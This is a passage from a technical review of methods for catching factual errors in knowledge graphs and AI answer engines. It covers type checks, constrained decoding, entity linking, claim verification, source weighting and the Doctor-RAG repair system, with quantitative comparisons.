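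On the real web, Google's programs had extracted "Kenya" both from a page that claimed it and from a Ugandan newspaper report that didn't. Dong reports that the method estimated a probability of 0.792 that the first page made the claim, 0.130 that the second did, and 0 that the triple was true. This is close to what a citation check requires, because the method judges whether a page makes a claim separately from whether the claim is true.

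Dong and colleagues used type checks and similar rules to identify some of the known errors for this work. They counted a triple as an extraction error if its subject and object were the same, if either had the wrong type, such as a person given as a birthplace, or if a value was out of range, such as an athlete weighing more than 1,000 pounds. These errors probably came from the extraction software, since few web pages make such claims.

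The rules caught 560 million impossible triples out of 2.8 billion, or 20%. Comparison with Freebase labelled another 740 million, about 590 million of them as false. The rules therefore found almost half of the triples that Dong and colleagues labelled false. Removing the triples the rules caught would still have left only 20% of the labelled triples true, up from 11.5%. The real share was probably higher, because Freebase lacks many correct values.

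The known errors turned out to matter more than the separation of pages from programs.

| Starting point | Area under the curve, pages and programs combined | Area under the curve, pages and programs separated |
|---|---|---|
| The same default reliability for all | 0.454 | 0.439 |
| Reliability estimated from the labelled triples | 0.630 | 0.693 |

With default settings, separating the two kinds of error made the ranking of triples slightly worse but made the probabilities more accurate on average. It improved the ranking only when the method started with labelled examples of good and bad triples.

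Dong and colleagues also checked 100 websites with high scores by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only two had more than one extraction error among the ten triples checked. But they reported that 95% of the sites in that sample consisted mainly of semi-structured data, and that fewer than 20% of all websites had enough extracted facts for a reliable score. The results therefore provide little evidence about ordinary prose, which is harder to read correctly.

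### True facts with wrong types

In the August 2026 study *Ontology-Driven Structural Regularization for Document-Level Relation Extraction*, Menotti, Marchesin and Silvello looked at why triples break type constraints. An ontology is a formal list of types and relations with rules for combining them. The researchers took these rules from Wikidata, a public database, and applied them to 1.5 million triples that distant supervision had matched to Wikipedia articles. Of these, 46,211 (3.07%) broke the rules.

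Menotti and colleagues checked a random sample of 400 rejected triples by hand. In 69% of them (±4.5 percentage points), at least one entity had the wrong type. For example, (France, capital, Paris) was rejected because the tagger had labelled Paris as a person. In the other 31%, the types were right but the relation was wrong.

If the sample is representative, about 32,000 of the rejected triples had wrong types. Many of those triples were probably true, since they originally came from Wikidata. A hard filter would have deleted them because of the typing errors, while joint inference might have corrected some of the types.

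The 69% figure may not apply to other systems. Distant supervision copies its relations from a database that mostly follows the rules, so when a triple breaks a rule, the most likely cause is a tagger error. A program that infers relations from loose patterns, as some of Google's did, would presumably get more of the relations wrong.

Menotti and colleagues removed every entity involved in a rejected triple, along with all that entity's other triples in the same article, because correcting the types would have taken too much manual work. This removed 208,665 triples, more than four for each one that broke a rule. They also removed entities involved in contradictions, such as two places each listed as the capital of the other, and added 72,609 missing inverses. For example, if the data stated that Paris was the capital of France, they added that France had Paris as its capital.

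They then trained two extraction models, ATLOP and DREEAM, each in two versions, on the original and the cleaned data.

| Model | F-measure, original data | F-measure, same number of triples removed at random | F-measure, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLOP with BERT | 42.3% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| ATLOP with RoBERTa | 43.6% | 43.5% | 44.3% |
| DREEAM with BERT | 39.5% | 40.1% | 44.9% |
| DREEAM with RoBERTa | 42.4% | 42.6% | 45.0% |

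All four improved by 0.8 to 5.4 points, while random removal hardly helped. The type constraints don't account for all of the gain, which came mostly from higher recall. The added inverses probably explain much of that increase in recall. In the predictions of ATLOP with BERT, the share of missing inverses fell from 43% to 6%.

### Incomplete rules and lost answers

Wikidata's constraints would have rejected some correct triples, so Menotti and colleagues also allowed any type that often appeared with a relation in hand-labelled data. They let every relation accept "miscellaneous", a type for things that fit no other type. This helps avoid rejecting true triples, but (Marie Curie, place of death, Nobel Prize) would pass if the tagger had labelled the prize as miscellaneous.

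Menotti and colleagues had the same problem with limits on the number of values. A person has only one date of death, but 15% of the hand-labelled examples of that relation broke this rule, often because an article gave both a full date and a year, such as "2 July 1931" and "1931", which counted as two dates. They therefore allowed two values.

Limiting a relation to one value could help with an error that type constraints can't catch. If a database lists both Warsaw and Paris as Marie Curie's birthplace, at least one must be wrong. The rule doesn't show which one, so the system needs further evidence. Dong and colleagues used such a rule in Knowledge-Based Trust, allowing only one value to be true for each subject and relation. They applied it even to relations such as "child", where several answers can be right, because it worked well enough in practice.

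Some trials lost few correct answers. Joint inference lowered recall by less than two percentage points on any relation in Roth and Yih's trial, and the type filter that Pink and colleagues tested on news articles lowered it by two points. Both trials used a few broad types. Finer types could catch more errors, such as a solar installer listed as a lender, but taggers assign them less reliably.

The benefit of a type check also depends on which errors a system makes. Before cleaning, 1.6% of the relations that ATLOP with BERT predicted broke a type constraint, while about 25% of its predictions were false. A perfect type filter could therefore have removed at most about 6% of the false predictions. At Google, type and range checks had caught almost half of the triples labelled false. Google's rules were stricter, which explains part of the difference. But ATLOP had also learned from many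 examples which types usually go together, so most of its remaining mistakes had the right types.

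## Trials of the older remedies on language models

A language model can use the right vocabulary for its triples and still get most of the facts wrong. *Text2KGBench* (Mihindukulasooriya, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023) gave two early open models a sentence, a list of relations and the types each relation accepts, and asked for triples. On sentences from Wikipedia, 83% of the triples from one model, Vicuna-13B, used a relation on the list, but the model's precision was only 38%.

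The 83% measures only whether the relation's name is on the list, not whether the entities it connects are of the right types. For example, Vicuna extracted that the film *Aparajito* had received an award called "Venice Film Festival". A festival isn't an award, but the triple counts as conforming because "award received" is on the list.

Flaws in the test partly explain the 38%. In *AutoOntic*, Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 check the test's reference triples, and it classified 48.8% of them as unsupported by their paired sentences. But Vicuna's precision rose only to 42% on sentences that people had selected as clear.

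### Type rules on extracted triples

In an earlier system, Wikontic, much the same team used type rules to correct triples instead of deleting them. Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues (2025), in *Wikontic*, describe these steps:

1. A model extracts a triple and suggests types, such as (Christopher Nolan, directed, Inception) with the types "human" and "film".
2. The system finds the ten closest types in Wikidata for each name, and the model picks one.
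3. The system lists the relations that Wikidata allows between those two types, and the model picks the one that fits the text.

In a test of the extracted triples, models used them alone to answer questions from MuSiQue, a collection in which each question requires several facts. GPT-4.1 mini had an F-measure of 55.9% with the type rules and 48.8% without them. The step that applies these rules also standardises the wording of relations, which makes facts easier to find, so the rules probably account for only part of the gain.

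About 3.5% of the triples still broke Wikidata's rules. When the researchers deleted these, the share of questions whose answer was in the triples fell from 96.2% to 93.8%. That is a difference of about two of the 80 test questions, so it could be chance. The whole process used about 12,700 input tokens and 900 output tokens per paragraph.

Other systems send the model a list of the rules its output broke and ask for corrections. *OntoLogX* (2025) describes such a loop for computer logs, and *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes one that repeats until no violations remain. These loops also target violations other than type violations. In the security reports that *ANCHOR* (2026) deals with, the most common fault is a missing field, such as malware listed without its hash algorithm. A model told to fill a gap might invent a value, which would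 then satisfy the rule.

All of these systems extract triples. None of them checks the prose of an answer engine.

### A type checker on 1,000 claims

In the audit of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues, a cited source contradicted 2.7% of the claims, or 27 in every 1,000. Assume that a tenth of those 27 break a type rule and that a checker catches every one that does. Assume also that the checker misreads 1% of the other 973 claims and wrongly flags them.

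errors caught = 27 × 0.10 ≈ 3

false alarms = 973 × 0.01 ≈ 10

More than three quarters of the checker's flags would be false alarms, and it would miss 24 of the 27 contradicted claims. The false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.3% for even half of the flags to be right. The checker might do slightly better, because the other 973 claims include about 84 that the cited pages disagree about or don't mention, and a few of those may also break type rules.

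The best measurements of both rates come from database questions. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) had seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, write queries to answer 210 questions about the protein database UniProt. A program then compared each query and its results with an ontology.

Invented questions about Dublin illustrate the method. If a model answers "When was Dublin founded?" by looking up Dublin's date of birth, the check flags the query because only people have birth dates. If the model answers "Who founded Dublin?" with a list of people born there, which is a relation conflation, the check passes the answer because every type fits.

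The table applies their rates to the 1,000 claims.

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Caught out of 27 | False alarms out of 973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions above | 10% | 1% | 3 | 10 |
| UniProt's own ontology, class membership only | 3.1% | 0.6% | 1 | 6 |
| UniProt's own ontology, with domains and ranges | 8.0% | 8.8% | 2 | 86 |
| Ontology derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 2 | 34 |
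| Ontology written by Claude Opus 5.5 from a summary with masked names | 5.0% | 1.8% | 1 | 18 |

The assumed 10% is close to the measured rates, but the assumed 1% looks optimistic. Checking domains and ranges against UniProt's own ontology flagged correct answers slightly more often than wrong ones. The full set of checks, which also required the ontology to declare every term in a query, flagged 18.9% of wrong answers and 16.8% of correct ones, hardly better than flagging at random. In a hand-checked sample, most false alarms came from terms that the data used but the ontology didn't declare.

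Testing only on planted faults would have made the ontology derived from the data look much more effective. It caught 75.6% of the faults that Orzechowski and colleagues planted in correct queries, but only 8.2% of the models' own wrong answers. Most planted faults made the query return nothing, which is easy to notice, while the models' mistakes usually returned plausible results.

This is a reason for caution about the results in *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (Kitzelmann, 2026), where the wrong answers were also planted. For questions about which drugs treat a disease, checking that each answer was a drug (a type check) raised precision from 66% to 70% without losing any correct answers. For questions that also ruled out a side effect, precision rose from 17% to 62%, mainly because the system could look up which drugs cause that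 side effect.

The rates for UniProt may not hold for prose. To replace the assumed 10%, someone could apply type rules by hand to a random sample of the 2,609 claims that Xu and colleagues labelled incorrect. If the true share is near 10%, a sample of about 400 would measure it to within three percentage points. To replace the 1%, they could run the checker on about 1,500 claims that people had confirmed as correct, which would give a margin of half a percentage point.

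### Prose without a schema

The main objection to such a checker is that open prose has no fixed schema, so no type rule applies to a sentence like "Paris was the making of Marie Curie". The checker must match even common relations to a list before it can apply a rule. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues counted it as an error when Vicuna wrote that Walt Disney "directed" a film and the list had "director".

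A checker can avoid false alarms on such claims by returning "not applicable", as the UniProt checker does, but the claims then go unchecked. If rules covered only half of the contradicted claims in the calculation above, the checker would catch one or two errors instead of three, assuming type violations were equally common in both halves.

Broad types worked well in older systems and may be enough, although broad rules let more errors through. A checker whose only types are person, place, organisation and date can reject "born in Pierre", but a rule that lets any organisation receive an award is rarely wrong and rarely catches an error. AutoOntic builds its own types and rules from text. In one test, limiting its type hierarchy to ten levels raised the share of subject rules that were related to the reference rules from 46% to 97%, but 91% of the rules were then broader than the reference.

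Another reply is that models can assign the types themselves. Chepurova and colleagues gave AutoOntic no schema, and 88% to 94% of its types either matched the reference type or were broader or narrower versions of it. The other 6% to 12% were unrelated to it. Some of those may be reasonable alternatives, but if a sixth of them caused a false alarm, the false-alarm rate would be at least 1%.

The rules were less reliable than the types. On the Wikidata sentences, only 46% to 64% of AutoOntic's rules were related to the reference rules when the hierarchy had no special limit. On another collection, the figure was 84% to 87%. A single overly broad type can make a whole rule vague.

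Model-written rules also vary from one attempt to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three ontologies for UniProt from the same unmasked summary, for less than a dollar each. Checks based on them flagged 3.2%, 6.6% and 24.3% of correct answers. A checker may miss the same errors that the model it checks misses. A check based on UniProt's ontology caught 14 percentage points fewer of the models' wrong answers when their prompts included that ontology than when their prompts included the one derived from the data.

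The third reply is that search companies already have large knowledge graphs, such as the one Google uses for AI Overviews. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (Jarnac, Chabot and Couceiro, 2024) gives an older figure of about two billion entities and 55 billion facts for Microsoft's Bing. A checker could look up Warsaw in such a graph instead of guessing its type.

This is the most convincing reply for well-known people and places, but it is weaker for a small solar company or someone who first appeared in the news this morning. A large graph can also have poor rules. Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, uses four relations that its own ontology doesn't declare, each between 15,000 and 90,000 times. A company could find such gaps by testing its rules on its own data before using them on answers.

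Together, the replies make a type checker for prose feasible, but most contradicted claims probably have the right types, and better schemas can't help catch those.

### Restricting what the model can write

Instead of checking a statement afterwards, a system can prevent the model from writing it. Constrained decoding does this by setting the probability of the next token to zero if that token would leave the list of allowed sequences:

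p′(xᵢ) = p(xᵢ) / Z if x₁ … xᵢ begins an allowed sequence, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, so the new probabilities add up to 1. *ClaimPKG* (2025) describes the usual way to store the list, a tree called a trie, in which each path from the root is the start of an allowed sequence.

Suppose a knowledge graph contains (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) and (Marie Curie, worked in, Paris). If the model may write only triples from the graph, then after "Marie Curie, born in" it has to write "Warsaw", even if it assigns "Paris" a higher probability. This prevents fabrication and relation conflation, as long as the graph is right. If the model only has to follow a schema, it can write any place after "born in", which rules out "Pierre" but still allows "Paris".

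*Reason-Align-Respond* (2025) uses the stricter version, which limits the model to triples in its knowledge graph. The model therefore can't output facts the graph lacks, and it repeats any mistake the graph contains. It can also select a true triple that doesn't answer the question, such as the one about working in Paris.

*Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) builds a small graph for each question, so it doesn't need a complete one. The model then has to answer from the graph's triples. For example, it can follow a path from the pianist Dag Achatz through *Symphonic Dances* and *West Side Story* to *Romeo and Juliet*. But the process that builds the graph can make mistakes, so this method can move an error to an earlier step.

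A milder restriction applies only to relations, which must come from a given list. In *Ontology-grounded Automatic Knowledge Graph Construction by LLM under Wikidata schema* (2024), extraction was slightly worse without that limit. This is weak evidence for the restriction, because the answer key used only the relations on the list.

These restrictions apply to triples and short answers. An answer engine would still have to turn the triples into prose, and the model could drop an attribution or mix up two people while doing so.

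### Linking names before answering

Entity linking targets entity conflation, which type rules can't catch when both entities are people. After choosing types, Wikontic searches its stored entries of a compatible type for up to ten similar names. It then uses a model to determine whether the new name refers to the same entity as any of them.

Linking may matter more than the type rules. In the test on MuSiQue, removing the type rules lowered F-measure by about 7 points, and removing linking as well lowered it by another 12. Linking probably helped mostly by matching different names for the same person, such as "Nolan" and "Christopher Nolan", whereas Ashley MacIsaac's complaint is about the opposite mistake, in which a system treated two people as one.

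Linking that merges entries too readily would make that mistake more common. Types can distinguish a city called Paris from a person called Paris, but two men called MacIsaac have the same type. The model that makes Wikontic's final decision compares names and types, which aren't enough to tell the two men apart. A safer linker would also compare dates, places and occupations, and keep two entries separate when the evidence for merging them was weak.

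*ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple system that has been adding facts to a large knowledge graph since May 2025. The system avoids much of the problem by reading mainly Wikipedia, where each article already belongs to a known person or thing. For other web pages, it needs a separate linking model. An answer engine usually faces this harder case, because a news article about "MacIsaac" doesn't come with an identifier.

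Apple's system only extracts facts. Wikontic's test is closer to an answer engine because the model answers questions, but it answers from stored triples and doesn't cite pages.

### Checking claims against their pages

A claim check tests whether the cited page supports the statement. It can catch source misattribution, fabrication, and relation conflation that a type checker misses because the types are correct. It can't catch a source error, and it may miss an entity conflation if the page is about a namesake.

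In Apple's system, a second model receives each extracted fact as a sentence, along with the source text, and answers yes or no. The system discards any fact that gets a "no", which reduced hallucinated extractions by 35%. Khorshidi and colleagues say the step adds little delay or computation.

*VeriCite* (Qian and Fan, 2025) tested a similar check on RAG answers with citations. A model drafts an answer, and an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, checks the draft's claims. The system then selects supporting evidence from each document, and the first model uses it to rewrite the answer. Across five open models and four question sets, this method significantly improved the citations and kept the answers about as correct as before. It adds a second round of writing and makes the user wait longer for the final answer.

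*CiteFix* (2025) proposes a faster alternative that corrects citations while the answer is still appearing. It splits the answer into factual points and matches each one to the retrieved documents. This can repair a wrong citation but not a false statement. It also selects sources after the model has written the claim, so a citation can become correct without becoming faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense.

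A checker that finds more errors doesn't necessarily improve the answers. Orzechowski and colleagues also asked each model to judge its own answers about UniProt. The models flagged more wrong answers than either the published ontology or the one derived from the data. In a separate test, Claude models caught all 41 planted changes of meaning that they judged, while both ontologies caught none. But when the models retried flagged answers, they spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. The models had no cited page to compare the answers with, so a check against a source might do better.

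At Google's scale, claim checks would also need a lot of computing. If half of all searches produce an overview with 13 claims, Google would have to check almost 4 billion claims an hour. Storing the results for common searches would reduce that number.

### Weighting sources and declining to answer

Source weighting targets source errors, such as the satirical advice to eat rocks, which a claim check passes.

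Apple's system ranks competing values for a fact by how many sources give each value, which program extracted it, that program's confidence and the amount of supporting detail. Precision was 91% for the facts the model first extracted and 98.8% after ranking. Khorshidi and colleagues don't report how many correct facts the ranking removed.

Counting sources works better on Wikipedia than it would on the open web. If several pages support the same false answer, as in the test by Wang and colleagues, counting sources makes the error more likely. Judging the sources themselves could help. Jarnac and colleagues report that DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia in many languages, scores conflicting facts by measures such as recency and source reputation. An answer engine would need such a score for almost any page on the web, but Dong and colleagues could reliably score fewer than a fifth of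 websites.

Good sources can disagree. French Wikipedia and Wikidata give dates five days apart for the start of Jacques Chirac's term as mayor of Paris. An answer engine could give both dates with their sources or indicate that the date is uncertain. Facebook's knowledge graph has used a similar rule, removing conflicting information if confidence in it is low and otherwise storing it with its source and a confidence level.

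Declining to answer can prevent any kind of error, but it also loses correct answers. On UniProt, withholding every answer flagged by the full published ontology would remove almost as large a share of the correct answers as of the wrong ones. Withholding those flagged by the ontology derived from the data would work better, because that ontology flagged wrong answers more than twice as often as correct ones.

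Whether that is good enough depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. If 9% are wrong, as in Oumi's test of AI Overviews, withholding the flagged answers would remove about 7 wrong answers and 32 correct ones per 1,000. Losing that many correct answers might be acceptable when the answers accuse someone of a crime, but not when they give opening hours.

Orzechowski and colleagues had models retry flagged answers instead of testing this policy, and they marked a model wrong if it declined to answer on the second attempt. A developer who used that score to choose between models would favour the ones that guess.

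### Doctor-RAG

Running a failed search again from the beginning wastes the parts that worked. In *Doctor-RAG*, Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that finds the earliest faulty step in a wrong answer, keeps everything before it and repairs only what follows. Doctor-RAG repairs one answer at a time, whereas Leung and colleagues changed their pipeline for all questions at once.

It sorts failures into four types:

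| Type | What went wrong | Repair | Cases | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format error | The answer was right but not in the required form | Rewrite the answer | 376 | 39.5% |
| Reasoning error | The model had enough evidence but drew the wrong conclusion | Keep the evidence and redo the reasoning | 420 | 24.1% |
| Retriever error | A sensible query missed the evidence | Reword the query and retrieve more passages | 1,633 | 17.1% |
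| Search error | The model searched for the wrong thing | Make a new plan and search again | 702 | 13.1% |

In one case, a system was asked whether Pulandian District or Kaiyuan is further south in China. It found pages placing Pulandian in the south of Liaoning province and Kaiyuan in the northeast, but answered "Kaiyuan". Doctor-RAG kept the pages and corrected the reasoning. A type check would not have caught the error, since both answers are places.

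Overall, Doctor-RAG repaired 20.1% of the wrong answers. This includes answers with format errors, which were already right in substance. Without them, the rate is about 17%.

With Qwen3 8B as the model, it still repaired more of the wrong answers from three search agents than a complete rerun did, at 19.8% to 22.5% compared with 9.8% to 16.6%. It was also faster, taking 233 to 403 seconds to process all the failures in a question set, while reruns took 474 to 927 seconds. The error types contributed more to the gain than the location of the fault did.

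About three quarters of the failures were retriever or search errors, according to labels from a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus. That is close to the share that Leung and colleagues' annotators traced to steps before generation. Doctor-RAG's own diagnosis agreed with the Qwen3.5-Plus labels 81.3% of the time. Replacing the 587 diagnoses that disagreed raised the repair rate for those cases only from 17.2% to 19.8%. Most of the disagreements were between retriever and search errors, which have similar repairs.

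The tests used small models and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A bigger limitation for an answer engine is that Jiao and colleagues gave Doctor-RAG only answers they already knew were wrong. Attempting to repair a correct answer can make it wrong, and their trial did not measure that risk.

Suppose 9 of every 100 answers are wrong and Doctor-RAG repairs 20% of them, or about two. An answer engine that can't tell which nine are wrong and runs the repair on all 100 will do more harm than good if it spoils more than 2% of the 91 correct answers.
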